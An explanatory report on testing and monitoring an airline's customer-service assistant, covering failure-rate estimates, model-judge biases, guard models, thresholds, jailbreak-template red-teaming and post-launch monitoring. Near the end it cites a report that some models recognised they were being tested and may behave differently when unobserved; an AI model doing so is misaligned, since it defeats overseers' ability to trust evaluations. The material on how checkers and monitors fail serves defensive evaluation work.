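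ALE needs about 1,000 judged responses, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. It also generates several thousand more responses that don't need judging. It requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which a company that rents its model usually cannot get. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on one small open model, Qwen3-8B, and mostly on short pieces of code. For now, it is more useful to model developers than to the airline.

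Nazeri and colleagues take a third approach, which calculates a guaranteed minimum for how often a model gives harmful responses. If the assistant starts its answer to a certain question with "Listen" 1% of the time, continues with "you" in 20% of those cases, and then says "idiot" in 5% of those, it insults at least 1 in 10,000 customers who ask that question. Their program searches for such word sequences and adds up their probabilities. The total can prove that a model is too risky to release, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful sequences.

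### Checking whether related answers agree

All these estimates require someone to decide whether each response is right. Software testers call whatever makes that decision a test oracle, and for open-ended questions a good one is often unavailable. Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem. The tester changes a question in a controlled way, gives the model both versions, and checks whether the answers have the relation they should. If they don't, at least one is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with large language models.

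For the airline's refund answers, a tester could use relations such as these:

| Change to the question | Required relation between the answers |
|---|---|
| Different wording, same facts | Same decision |
| Different customer name | Same decision and similar tone |
| Ticket price of $500 instead of $400 | Any full refund rises by $100 |
| Cancellation 10 hours after booking instead of 20 | A full refund at 20 hours means a full refund at 10 |

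A program can generate thousands of such pairs, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Like repeated sampling, however, the method misses consistent errors. An assistant that always says "48 hours", for example, satisfies all four relations. The tester can catch this error by moving the cancellation from 23 to 25 hours after booking and checking that the decision changes, but then the correct rule has to be built into the test.

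Answers also vary at random. If each answer has a 5% chance of being "48 hours", two answers to the same question will disagree 9.5% of the time. A single disagreement after the question is reworded therefore doesn't show that the rewording caused it. The airline can also ask the unchanged question in pairs and compare how often the answers disagree. If reworded pairs disagree 20% of the time and identical pairs 9.5%, the wording probably accounts for the difference. The disagreement between identical pairs is also worth fixing, since a customer who asks twice should not get two different refund periods.

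## Errors of the checker and where to set the threshold

The failure rates in the previous section are accurate only if whoever judges the responses can tell bad ones from good ones. A company with thousands of responses to judge usually leaves most of the work to another language model, which also makes mistakes. Those mistakes distort the measured failure rate. At run time, they also let some bad responses reach users and cause some needless refusals.

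### How well language models judge responses

Model checkers are usually evaluated by how often they agree with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 models with human labels in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the model decides which of two responses is better, the best models agreed with human experts about 85% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.5. Chance doesn't fully explain this gap, because if guessing would produce agreement on a third of the pairs, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so the models probably had the most trouble with close calls.

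On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A model whose judgments match people's preferences may therefore be poor at detecting factual errors, such as a wrong refund period.

Human labels contain errors too, and *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing how often a checker agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators read the same 80 conversations with an assistant that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 90% of them (a kappa of 0.61), but one annotator found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a defect. An airline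 whose checker disagrees with a single reviewer 10% of the time should therefore have a second reviewer look at those cases before concluding that the checker is wrong.

The order of the options can also affect a verdict. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Asking such a checker the same question again will not reveal this bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no preference for either position.

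The airline's checker judges one response at a time, but the order in which its instructions list the possible verdicts may still affect its errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked models to answer "A" to flag a text and "B" to let it through, then swapped the letters. On a set of moral judgments, OLMo-2-7B at first missed 80% of the bad items and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Rewording the instructions had less effect, changing which mistake was more common in only one of twelve comparisons. The airline can run its checker with both letter orders and have a person review the responses that get different verdicts.

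#### Checking a model with the same model

Using the assistant's own model to check its responses is convenient, but models seem to be lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using objective criteria that a program can verify. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed solutions as failed solutions from unrelated models, although 97% of all its verdicts were right. The effect was much weaker for simple instructions such as "no commas". On medical conversations, where the criteria were partly subjective, favouritism shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points.

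*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) offers a simpler explanation for many findings that models favour their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. The study compared how readily models chose their own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same questions. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. In one test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote on average, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

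Both explanations suggest that the airline should build the checker on a different model from the assistant's, because a checker built on the same model will be weakest where the assistant fails. A different model helps only if it knows the subject better or at least fails on different questions. The airline should also avoid telling the checker who wrote the response. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the author. Labelling a text as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.

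### Correcting a measured failure rate

Suppose the airline has a checker judge 10,000 responses to baggage questions, and it flags 600, or 6%. From earlier tests, the airline knows that the checker misses 20% of incorrect responses and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones. The flagged responses are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

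Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The airline's real failure rate is therefore (0.06 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.04), or about 2.6%, which is less than half of the 6% that the checker flags. If 263 of the 10,000 responses are incorrect, the checker catches about 210 of them and wrongly flags about 390 of the others, for a total of 600.

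*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when fewer than one in six responses is incorrect and too low when more are.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which the airline has to estimate from responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the airline's estimates come from 100 incorrect and 500 correct responses, the 95% interval for the true rate of incorrect responses runs from about 0.3% to 4.9%. Labelling 5,000 correct responses narrows it to between 1.7% and 3.6%, while labelling more incorrect ones hardly helps. Most responses are correct, so a small error in the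 false-alarm rate affects far more responses than the same error in the other rate.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if incorrect responses are much more common in the labelled set than in practice, provided the checker's two error rates are the same in both. The airline can therefore collect known incorrect responses from complaints, although the ones customers noticed may also be easier for the checker to detect.

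With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to systems that sometimes recommend titles missing from the catalogue. For one catalogue, one of the checker's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Correcting for the checker's errors may not be worth the trouble if people have to label responses anyway, since they could read a random sample and count the failures. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 1% of responses are incorrect, a checker that is equally accurate on good and bad responses has to be right about 99% of the time to add precision. In their test on people's preferences between chatbots, none of seven model judges was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

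#### When the error rates change

The formula also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the responses being measured as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and used those rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

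Comparing two versions of an assistant is especially risky because the checker's error rates can differ between them. Suppose the old version gives incorrect responses 2% of the time and the new one 1%, but the new version's different writing style raises the checker's false-alarm rate from 4% to 6%. The checker flags 5.5% of the old responses and 6.7% of the new ones. If the airline corrects both figures using the checker's error rates on the old version, it estimates that 2.0% of the old responses and 3.6% of the new ones are incorrect, and it rejects the better version.

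Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, using the same error rates to correct two models' results made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the formula, 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. A small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. On the biology questions, one checker's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The airline should therefore label some responses from each new version before comparing it with the old one.

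Correcting a measured failure rate for the checker's errors doesn't help if the checker never flags anything, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less. The automatic gate in the food-ordering study passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human readers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes didn't affect the results. An airline whose checker reports no failures should test it on known bad responses to see whether it flags any.

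### False alarms when failures are rare

Ten of the airline's 1,000,000 monthly responses are toxic. Suppose a checker catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good responses. It flags about 10,009 responses a month, and about one in 1,100 of those is toxic. If the system blocks them all, it stops nine toxic responses but also refuses about 10,000 customers who would have received good ones. If a person instead spends a minute reading each flagged response before it goes out, the work takes 167 hours a month, about one full-time job.

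The same false-alarm rate is much easier to accept for incorrect responses, because there are 10,000 of them. A checker that misses 20% of them would catch 8,000 and wrongly flag 9,900 correct responses, so nearly half of its flags would be right.

The correction formula doesn't work for toxic responses because the number of false alarms varies by about 100 from month to month by chance alone, and there are only nine real cases. People have to read the flagged responses and count the toxic ones.

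The airline could send the flagged responses to a second, slower checker. If this checker wrongly flags 10% of the good responses it receives, people would still have to review about 1,000 a month, which takes 17 hours. But the second checker may also release some of the nine toxic responses.

Alternatively, the airline can raise the checker's score threshold. This works only if the checker scores likely insults higher than possible ones. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared a small classifier with guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They were about equally accurate overall, but the classifier caught far more harmful texts when few false alarms were allowed. The reasoning models' scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1. If nine toxic responses and 10,000 good ones all score 0.99, no threshold can separate them.

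### Models that err in opposite directions

Hu's Safety-Flag shows how much a checker's errors depend on the choice of model. It gives every model the same items in the same format, about 200 from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The model decides whether to flag each item and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also records the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter as a second measure of confidence.

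The table gives the results for six general-purpose models. The last column shows the error rate after people take over the half of the items on which the model was least confident.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | All errors | Calibration error | Errors in the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 12.6 points | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 16.8 points | 8.4% |
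| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 19.5 points | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 19.7 points | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 12.7 points | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 36.8 points | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags almost everything, including someone's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B lets most harmful items through, including a demand to keep disabled children out of public schools. That demand contains no slur, and neither does the polite remark to the airline customer in a wheelchair. The models' ranking stayed the same when Hu left out any one of the seven benchmarks.

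Four guard models trained specifically for moderation raised fewer false alarms. On six of the benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. WildGuard had the lowest combined error, wrongly flagging 13.1% and missing 10.9%, but its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

An airline's error rates would differ from these. Some of the harmless items look harmful by design, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary questions about baggage. Most items are users' messages or single statements, not an assistant's responses. The models in the table are also small and fairly old, and newer ones may do better. Hu tested OpenAI's more recent gpt-5.4-mini for reference, and it still missed 19.4% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones.

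### Whether the checker's confidence means anything

A checker is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. To compute the calibration error in the table, Hu sorted each model's verdicts into ten groups by confidence and found the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size.

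All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which adjusts the probabilities of "flag" and "do not flag" in the same way that developers adjust a model's token probabilities when it generates text. A temperature above 1 moves both probabilities towards 50%. The best value for Gemma-2-9B was about 6.2, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 68%. This reduced the model's calibration error from 16.9 to 3.7 points on items that Hu had not used to choose the temperature.

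Temperature scaling does not change the verdicts or their ranking by confidence, so the model makes the same mistakes. A low calibration error does not mean that a checker is good. OLMo-2-7B has one of the lowest calibration errors in the table but misses more than half of the harmful items.

The airline has to calibrate its checker on its own responses. Half of Hu's items are harmful, so probabilities fitted to them would be far too high for the airline, as with Perspective API's scores.

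### Choosing what people should read

Hu measured how much a model's error rate falls when people take over the half of the items on which its confidence is lowest. Taking over a random half would leave the error rate on the rest unchanged. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, because its confidence was usually lower when it was wrong. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. That model made many of its mistakes with high confidence, and reviewers who see only the low-confidence items will miss them.

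The models' stated confidence on the 10-point scale was better calibrated than the probability of the chosen letter but worse at identifying errors. A company that can get the probabilities should use them to select cases. If it can't, the stated confidence is an acceptable substitute.

Half of the airline's responses would be 500,000 a month, too many to read. Reviewing only the least confident 20% still reduced Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the rest to 7.3%. The airline could review the least confident 20% of just its 50,000 monthly refund answers, where mistakes cost the most. That would be 10,000 answers, which take 167 hours to read at a minute each. Responses on which two checkers disagree are also worth reviewing.

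People also need to read a random sample of the responses that the checker passed, because this is the only way to find out how many incorrect ones it misses. If it misses 20% of the 10,000 incorrect responses, about one in 500 of the passed responses is incorrect, and a reader who checks 1,000 of them will find about two. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but finding 20 would show that far more incorrect responses are passing than expected. Toxic responses are too rare for their miss rate to be checked this way.

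### What each mistake costs

The best checker depends on how common failures are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Hu combines these in one formula:

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, and Miss is the miss rate. λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. R is the average loss per item, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

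The table assumes that 5% of the items are harmful and compares OLMo-2-7B, which flags little, with Qwen2.5-32B, which flags more. The last column, which is not in Hu's comparison, gives the loss from letting everything through unchecked.

| Cost of a miss | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm (λ = 1) | 0.120 | 0.181 | 0.050 |
| Ten times a false alarm (λ = 10) | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.500 |

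OLMo-2-7B is better than Qwen2.5-32B if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, because it raises fewer false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B catches more harmful content, so it is better if a miss is ten times as bad. The two are equal when a miss is about 3.7 times as bad (λ ≈ 3.7). At this share of harmful items, using neither model is best until λ reaches about 3.9, and Qwen2.5-32B is best above that. OLMo-2-7B is therefore never the best of the three options, although Hu concludes that it is the better choice when harmful content is rare.

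A wrong refund answer costs the airline $16 on average, and a false alarm costs it a $4 telephone call, so λ is 4. Without a checker, the 2,500 wrong answers a month cost $40,000. A checker with a 20% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate lets through 500 wrong answers, which cost $8,000, and wrongly stops 1,900 correct ones, which cost $7,600. The formula leaves out the calls from the 2,000 customers whose wrong answers the checker rightly stops, which cost another $8,000. With these included, the total is $23,600, so the checker saves $16,400 a month before its own running costs.

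The case for blocking toxic responses is less clear. If the checker catches nine of ten toxic responses and has a 1% false-alarm rate, blocking saves money only if a toxic response costs more than about 1,100 false alarms, or roughly $4,400 at $4 per false alarm. Most insults reach a single customer and cost much less, but one that ends up in the newspapers might cost far more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, blocking would save money if a toxic response cost more than about $44, so the airline gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching the remaining tenth of toxic responses.

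The costs also determine the threshold for a single response. If a response is bad with probability s, letting it through costs sλ on average, and stopping it costs 1 − s. Stopping it is cheaper when s exceeds 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, the threshold is 0.2, which corresponds to the 80% confidence that the assistant needed before answering a refund question. Including the cost of telephone calls from customers whose answers were rightly stopped raises the threshold to 0.25.

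This calculation needs calibrated probabilities. If an overconfident checker gives a 1% chance that an answer is wrong when the real chance is 32%, the system will send an answer that it should have stopped.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal methods set a threshold without requiring calibrated scores. Suppose the airline wants to miss at most 10% of incorrect responses. It collects 99 responses that people have confirmed are incorrect, has the checker score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It uses the tenth-lowest score as its threshold and flags every response with at least that score.

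If the next incorrect response comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The checker misses it only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10%. This guarantee holds for any checker, however badly its scores are calibrated. To reduce the probability of a miss to 1%, the airline would use the lowest of the 99 scores as the threshold.

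The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A poor checker may have to flag half of all good responses to keep its misses below 10%. The 10% is also an average over all topics, so the checker could miss 5% of wrong refund periods and 40% of wrong baggage rules. At ten toxic responses a month, the airline would also need almost a year to collect 99 of them.

Researchers have used related methods to decide when a model should decline to answer or pass a case on. *Trust or Escalate*, cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), uses labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model.

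The guarantee fails when customers start asking different questions. Suppose a strike begins, and half of the assistant's incorrect responses are now about compensation for cancelled flights. None of the 99 examples covered this topic, so the checker scores many of these errors too low and misses 40% of them. If it still misses 10% of the others, the overall miss rate at the same threshold is 25%, and the airline can't tell from the checker's output that anything has changed. An increase in the same kinds of errors as before would not have broken the guarantee, because the airline set the threshold using only incorrect responses.

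The 99 examples should also come from different conversations, because errors within one conversation tend to resemble each other. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI agents, where each step depends on the ones before it. The paper mentions versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some dependence and change, but nobody has yet extended these to systems with several layers of checks. It also notes that a company has to re-estimate its error rates whenever it replaces the underlying model. The airline can do this on a schedule by labelling recent failures and dropping old ones, and should do it immediately after an event like the strike.

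### Two checkers that share blind spots

If two checkers each miss 10% of bad responses, between 0% and 10% will get past both, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are independent, 1% will (10% × 10%).

A few very difficult cases are enough to make this 1% far too low. Suppose 5% of bad responses, such as polite insults, get past every checker, and each checker independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall, but two together miss about 5.3%, more than five times the 1% the airline would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. A third checker of the same kind would barely help, because it would miss the same 5%.

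Language models may share blind spots for several reasons. Bensalem and colleagues note that even different models share much of their training data and, in a layered system, examine the same text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, so a checker from another company may still be lenient with an assistant that resembles it. When Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five model families by majority vote, favouritism decreased but did not disappear. The improvement came more from the quality of the judges than from the variety of families.

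A fixed rule that compares refund periods with a table works very differently from a language model, so it may add more protection than a second model with a lower miss rate. The airline can test this by running both the rule and the second model on the bad responses that its first checker missed. If the first checker misses 10% of bad responses and the second catches 70 of 100 such misses, the joint miss rate is about 3%, whatever the second checker's score on other tests.

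## Building the checks into a company's system

A rule that compares refund periods with a table is useful only if somebody updates the table when the fare rules change. The airline therefore needs a person responsible for each check and a record of that person's decisions. It could divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who decides | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| List the forbidden failures | Legal and customer service managers, with engineers | Definition, example and severity of each failure |
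| Build the test set | Customer service staff who know the fare rules | Question, right answer, the rule behind it and its date |
| Set pass marks | The executive who answers for the assistant | Pass marks, before the test, and any exceptions |
| Check responses at run time | Engineers, within limits that the executive sets | Response, verdict, score and checker version |
| Read live conversations | Reviewers who did not build the assistant | Sample size, failures and disagreements |
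| Handle complaints | One complaints manager | Time received, cause, correction, customers affected |
| Retest after a change | A release manager who can stop a launch | Versions of the model, prompt and documents, with results |

### Listing the forbidden failures

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two of its chatbots before opening them to the public. The agency first listed general risks from published frameworks, considered how each might occur in its own services, and grouped them as undesirable content, specialised advice (legal, financial or medical) and political content. It included political content because Singapore's public service has to stay neutral. Goh and colleagues recommend having legal, product, technical and compliance staff review such a list, since each group will notice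 different omissions.

Every entry has a definition and an example, and some have levels of severity. For self-harm, the example of the more urgent level is a message about how strong the breeze is "up here", which a search for words like "suicide" would miss. The airline's list could begin like this:

| Forbidden failure | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages someone from flying because of a disability | "You may find it more comfortable to travel with another airline." | Critical |
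| Accuses a named person of a crime | "Police arrested Martin Keller for selling forged tickets." | Critical |
| Misstates a refund, fee or deadline | "You can cancel within 48 hours." | Serious |
| Gives wrong information that costs the customer little | The lounge's opening time is an hour off | Minor |

Such lists tend to grow too long to use. Goh and colleagues advise separating two risks only if the company would handle them differently. The airline doesn't need separate entries for insults about intelligence and insults about appearance, because it would block both.

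### Letting fixed code supply binding facts

The airline can avoid some of these failures by having ordinary software, rather than the model, supply the facts. Suppose a customer writes, "Booked last night, plans changed, can I get my money back?" The model only has to recognise a refund question and identify the booking. The software then looks up the booking record, applies the fare rule with its 24-hour and seven-day limits, and puts the results into a sentence that the legal department has approved, such as "You can cancel this booking until 9:40 this evening and get your $400 back." The model may add a sympathetic remark about the change of plans, but it cannot alter the approved sentence.

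Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, make a general case for designs of this kind. They write about programs that develop software, where two runs may produce different code that works equally well. In their view, a company should control the differences that matter to later steps and ignore the others. It first defines a function π that picks out the relevant properties of a result. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if

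π(y) = π(y′)

For a refund answer, π could extract the amount, the deadline and the conditions, but not the wording. A result takes effect only if its relevant properties meet requirements that the company set before the run and that the model cannot change.

Mandl and colleagues recommend using a language model only where fixed rules or code will not do. A refund deadline doesn't need a model, but understanding the customer's message usually does. They also suggest choosing the type of check by how easily someone can check the result and reverse its effect. Applied to the airline, their scheme looks like this:

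| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Choosing a seat: software accepts it automatically | Suggesting sights in Lisbon: send it and review a sample later |
| **Irreversible** | Cancelling a ticket: strict check beforehand | Settling a claim for a missed funeral: a person decides |

An airline can correct a wrong statement about refunds in its next message, but the correction won't undo the harm if the customer has already cancelled a ticket because of it.

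Fixed code does not remove every error. If the airline cancelled the flight but the model treats the question as an ordinary cancellation, the code will give the refund period for an ordinary cancellation. Suppose this happens with one refund question in 250. Then 200 customers a month get a wrong answer, compared with 2,500 when the model stated the refund period itself. An error in the code would affect every customer it applies to, but it would also appear every time a tester tried that case.

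The rules may also omit something. Mandl and colleagues give the example of a program that must reject invalid bank account numbers. If nobody specified whether lowercase letters are acceptable, one version may accept them and another reject them, and both will pass every test. The airline could have the same problem if its fare rules don't mention tickets bought through a travel agent.

Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines are untested, but they cite an experiment by Dhage on AI agents doing regulated tasks. Restricting the agents' choices or checking their final output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. In most configurations, the runs became fully reproducible only after software also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before the agent used any tools. This is a reason for the airline to check the model's choice of rule and booking before the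 code runs. However, reproducible runs aren't necessarily correct, because the model could choose the same wrong rule every time.

### Building the test set

The airline should test the whole assistant, including its instructions, document search and filters, because these parts can change how the underlying model behaves. A developer's published safety score for the model alone is a poor substitute. Goh and colleagues treat each chatbot as a black box, sending it messages as a user would and judging only its replies.

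The airline's release test could have three parts with separate scores:

| Part | Questions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 1,000 | A random sample of customers' messages, without names and booking numbers |
| Likely disputes | 600 | Past complaints, arguments with telephone staff, and cases just inside or outside each fare rule |
| Provocations | 400 | Staff who try to make the assistant insult, accuse or promise |

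The random sample shows how the assistant performs for customers in general. It will contain few of the cases that lead to claims, so the airline has to collect those deliberately. Staff can start with questions where the assistant might contradict another page of the website, as in the Air Canada case. For each fare rule, a program can also generate cases at the limit and on either side of it, such as flights six, seven and eight days away.

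Goh and colleagues recommend that each provocation target a single risk and have a clear meaning. "How to beat someone", for example, could be about chess or violence, so a harmless answer may not show that the model handles violent requests safely. They also vary the form of the provocations, because a model that refuses a direct request may agree with the same idea when a user presents it as an opinion. Their prompts include Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, which tests written elsewhere usually leave out.

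GovTech wrote 1,600 basic prompts and put them into templates that people use to get around a model's restrictions, which produced 33,600 harder prompts, or 21 for each basic one. Testing 21 versions of the same request reveals less than testing 21 different requests would, but it let the agency see how much each chatbot's score changed when the attacks became more sophisticated.

The agency marked the responses using refusal as a practical stand-in for safety. The two chatbots responded quite differently, and a language model acting as judge recognised their refusals better than the other methods did. Counting refusals as successes is reasonable for provocations, but an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. Goh and colleagues therefore advise measuring usefulness separately, which the airline could do with its ordinary questions.

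According to Goh and colleagues, the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to fix them before launch, and the people responsible became more confident in the chatbots. The paper reports no scores, so readers cannot tell how often the chatbots failed or how much they improved. The added confidence is weak evidence of safety, because tests that missed the important failures would have raised it too. The agency later developed Litmus, a shared testing platform, and Sentinel, a platform for filters, so that each team would not have to build its own.

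Test sets go out of date. If the refund period changes and nobody updates the expected answers, the test will fail correct responses and pass wrong ones. Engineers who know the questions may also adjust the assistant until it answers those questions correctly, but not others. The airline can keep a third of the questions hidden from them and replace some every month.

### Setting pass marks by severity

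These tests have no standard pass mark. Goh and colleagues suggest using the first results as a baseline and reading the failures to decide which are tolerable. But a bad first version can make a slightly better second one look acceptable. The airline can avoid this by deciding, before it sees any results, which of the possible failures on its list it could defend to a customer.

The airline might keep its pass mark of 98.5% for ordinary questions and reject any version that produces a critical failure anywhere in the test. For the 600 likely disputes, it could allow up to two errors. A version that gets only one such question in 1,000 wrong would then fail about 2% of the time, compared with 45% if no errors were allowed. However, a version that gets 1% wrong would still pass 6% of the time.

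A failed test should lead to a correction before anyone runs it again. Without a correction, allowing three attempts would raise the chance of passing for the version with a 1% error rate from 6% to about 17%, if its errors are independent. If the executive approves a launch despite a failed test, the record should include the reason and a deadline for fixing the fault.

Even a strict rule for critical failures offers limited protection. If the system answers 1,000 ordinary questions without a critical failure, it could still, by the rule of three, produce up to 3,000 such failures a month, so the airline also has to check responses as customers receive them.

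### Checking a response while the customer waits

Most assistants display their text as the model writes it, which makes the wait feel shorter. Suppose the first word is ready after half a second, the complete response takes another three seconds, and each check takes 0.2 seconds.

| Method | Customer sees the first text after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Display every word at once, check at the end | 0.5 seconds | The customer may already have read a bad response |
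| Hold back and check one sentence at a time | About 1.3 seconds | The checker does not know what comes next |
| Hold back and check the whole response | 3.7 seconds | The customer looks at an empty screen |

A sentence can be wrong by itself but right in context, so checking one sentence at a time is an imperfect compromise. For example, "You'll get a full refund" may be followed by "This applies only if your flight is at least seven days away." A strict checker will block the first sentence, and a lenient one will let it through even when the condition never follows. The software can delete a response that is already partly displayed, but this looks suspicious to the user.

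How the airline checks a response can depend on the topic. It could check a whole response before showing any of it if the response concerns compensation or a named person, and check answers about seats or lounges one sentence at a time. Approved sentences from fixed code can appear almost immediately.

Computing usually costs less than false alarms. If a check costs a tenth of a cent, checking 1,000,000 responses a month costs $1,000. A false-alarm rate of 1% blocks 9,900 of the 990,000 good responses, and if each leads to a $4 telephone call, the airline pays almost $40,000. When a response is blocked, customers are likely to be less annoyed if the software passes the conversation to a member of staff who can read it than if they have to start again on the telephone.

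DoorDash, an American delivery company, described a system of this kind in 2024. Its assistant uses the company's help articles to answer questions from thousands of delivery drivers a day. An earlier, more sophisticated checker was too slow and expensive, so the company adopted a two-stage check. The first stage quickly measures how closely a response resembles the relevant article, and a language model examines the response only if the resemblance is weak. DoorDash reported 90% fewer hallucinations and 99% fewer serious compliance problems. These are the company's own figures, and a 90% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. The first stage could also miss serious errors in an airline's responses, because a sentence copied from the fare rules but wrongly saying "48 hours" would still closely resemble them.

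The airline also has to decide what happens when the checker breaks down. In an average hour, the assistant gives about 1,400 responses, of which 14 are incorrect. If the software sends them all unchecked, those 14 reach customers. If it stops them all, nearly 1,400 people get no answer. It is probably better to send unchecked answers about baggage but stop those about named people. Engineers should program this choice beforehand, because nobody will have time to consider it during a breakdown.

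### Reading live conversations

A release test covers only situations its designers thought of. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons to keep measuring after launch. It notes that outputs vary, that real users behave less predictably than testers, and that some models have recognised that they were being tested and may behave differently when they are not. The report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that tested methods and a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. It lists how often to monitor and how much to automate among the open questions.

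The airline can roughly answer the first question from its own numbers. Its staff read 500 random responses a day and expect five to be incorrect. If they raise an alarm whenever they find ten or more, they will raise one by chance on about 3% of days, or once a month, even when the failure rate hasn't changed. If the failure rate doubles to 2%, the chance of an alarm is 54% each day, so they will usually notice within two days. Such a change would be much harder to detect if they read only 100 responses a day.

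Reading random conversations is a poor way to find rare or expensive failures, so the reviewers also need a targeted sample. It could include conversations in which the customer asked the same question twice, demanded a human or mentioned a lawyer. Failures in this sample should not count towards the overall failure rate, because the airline chose these conversations for their likely problems. Reviewers should read whole conversations, since an answer that is correct by itself may contradict an earlier one.

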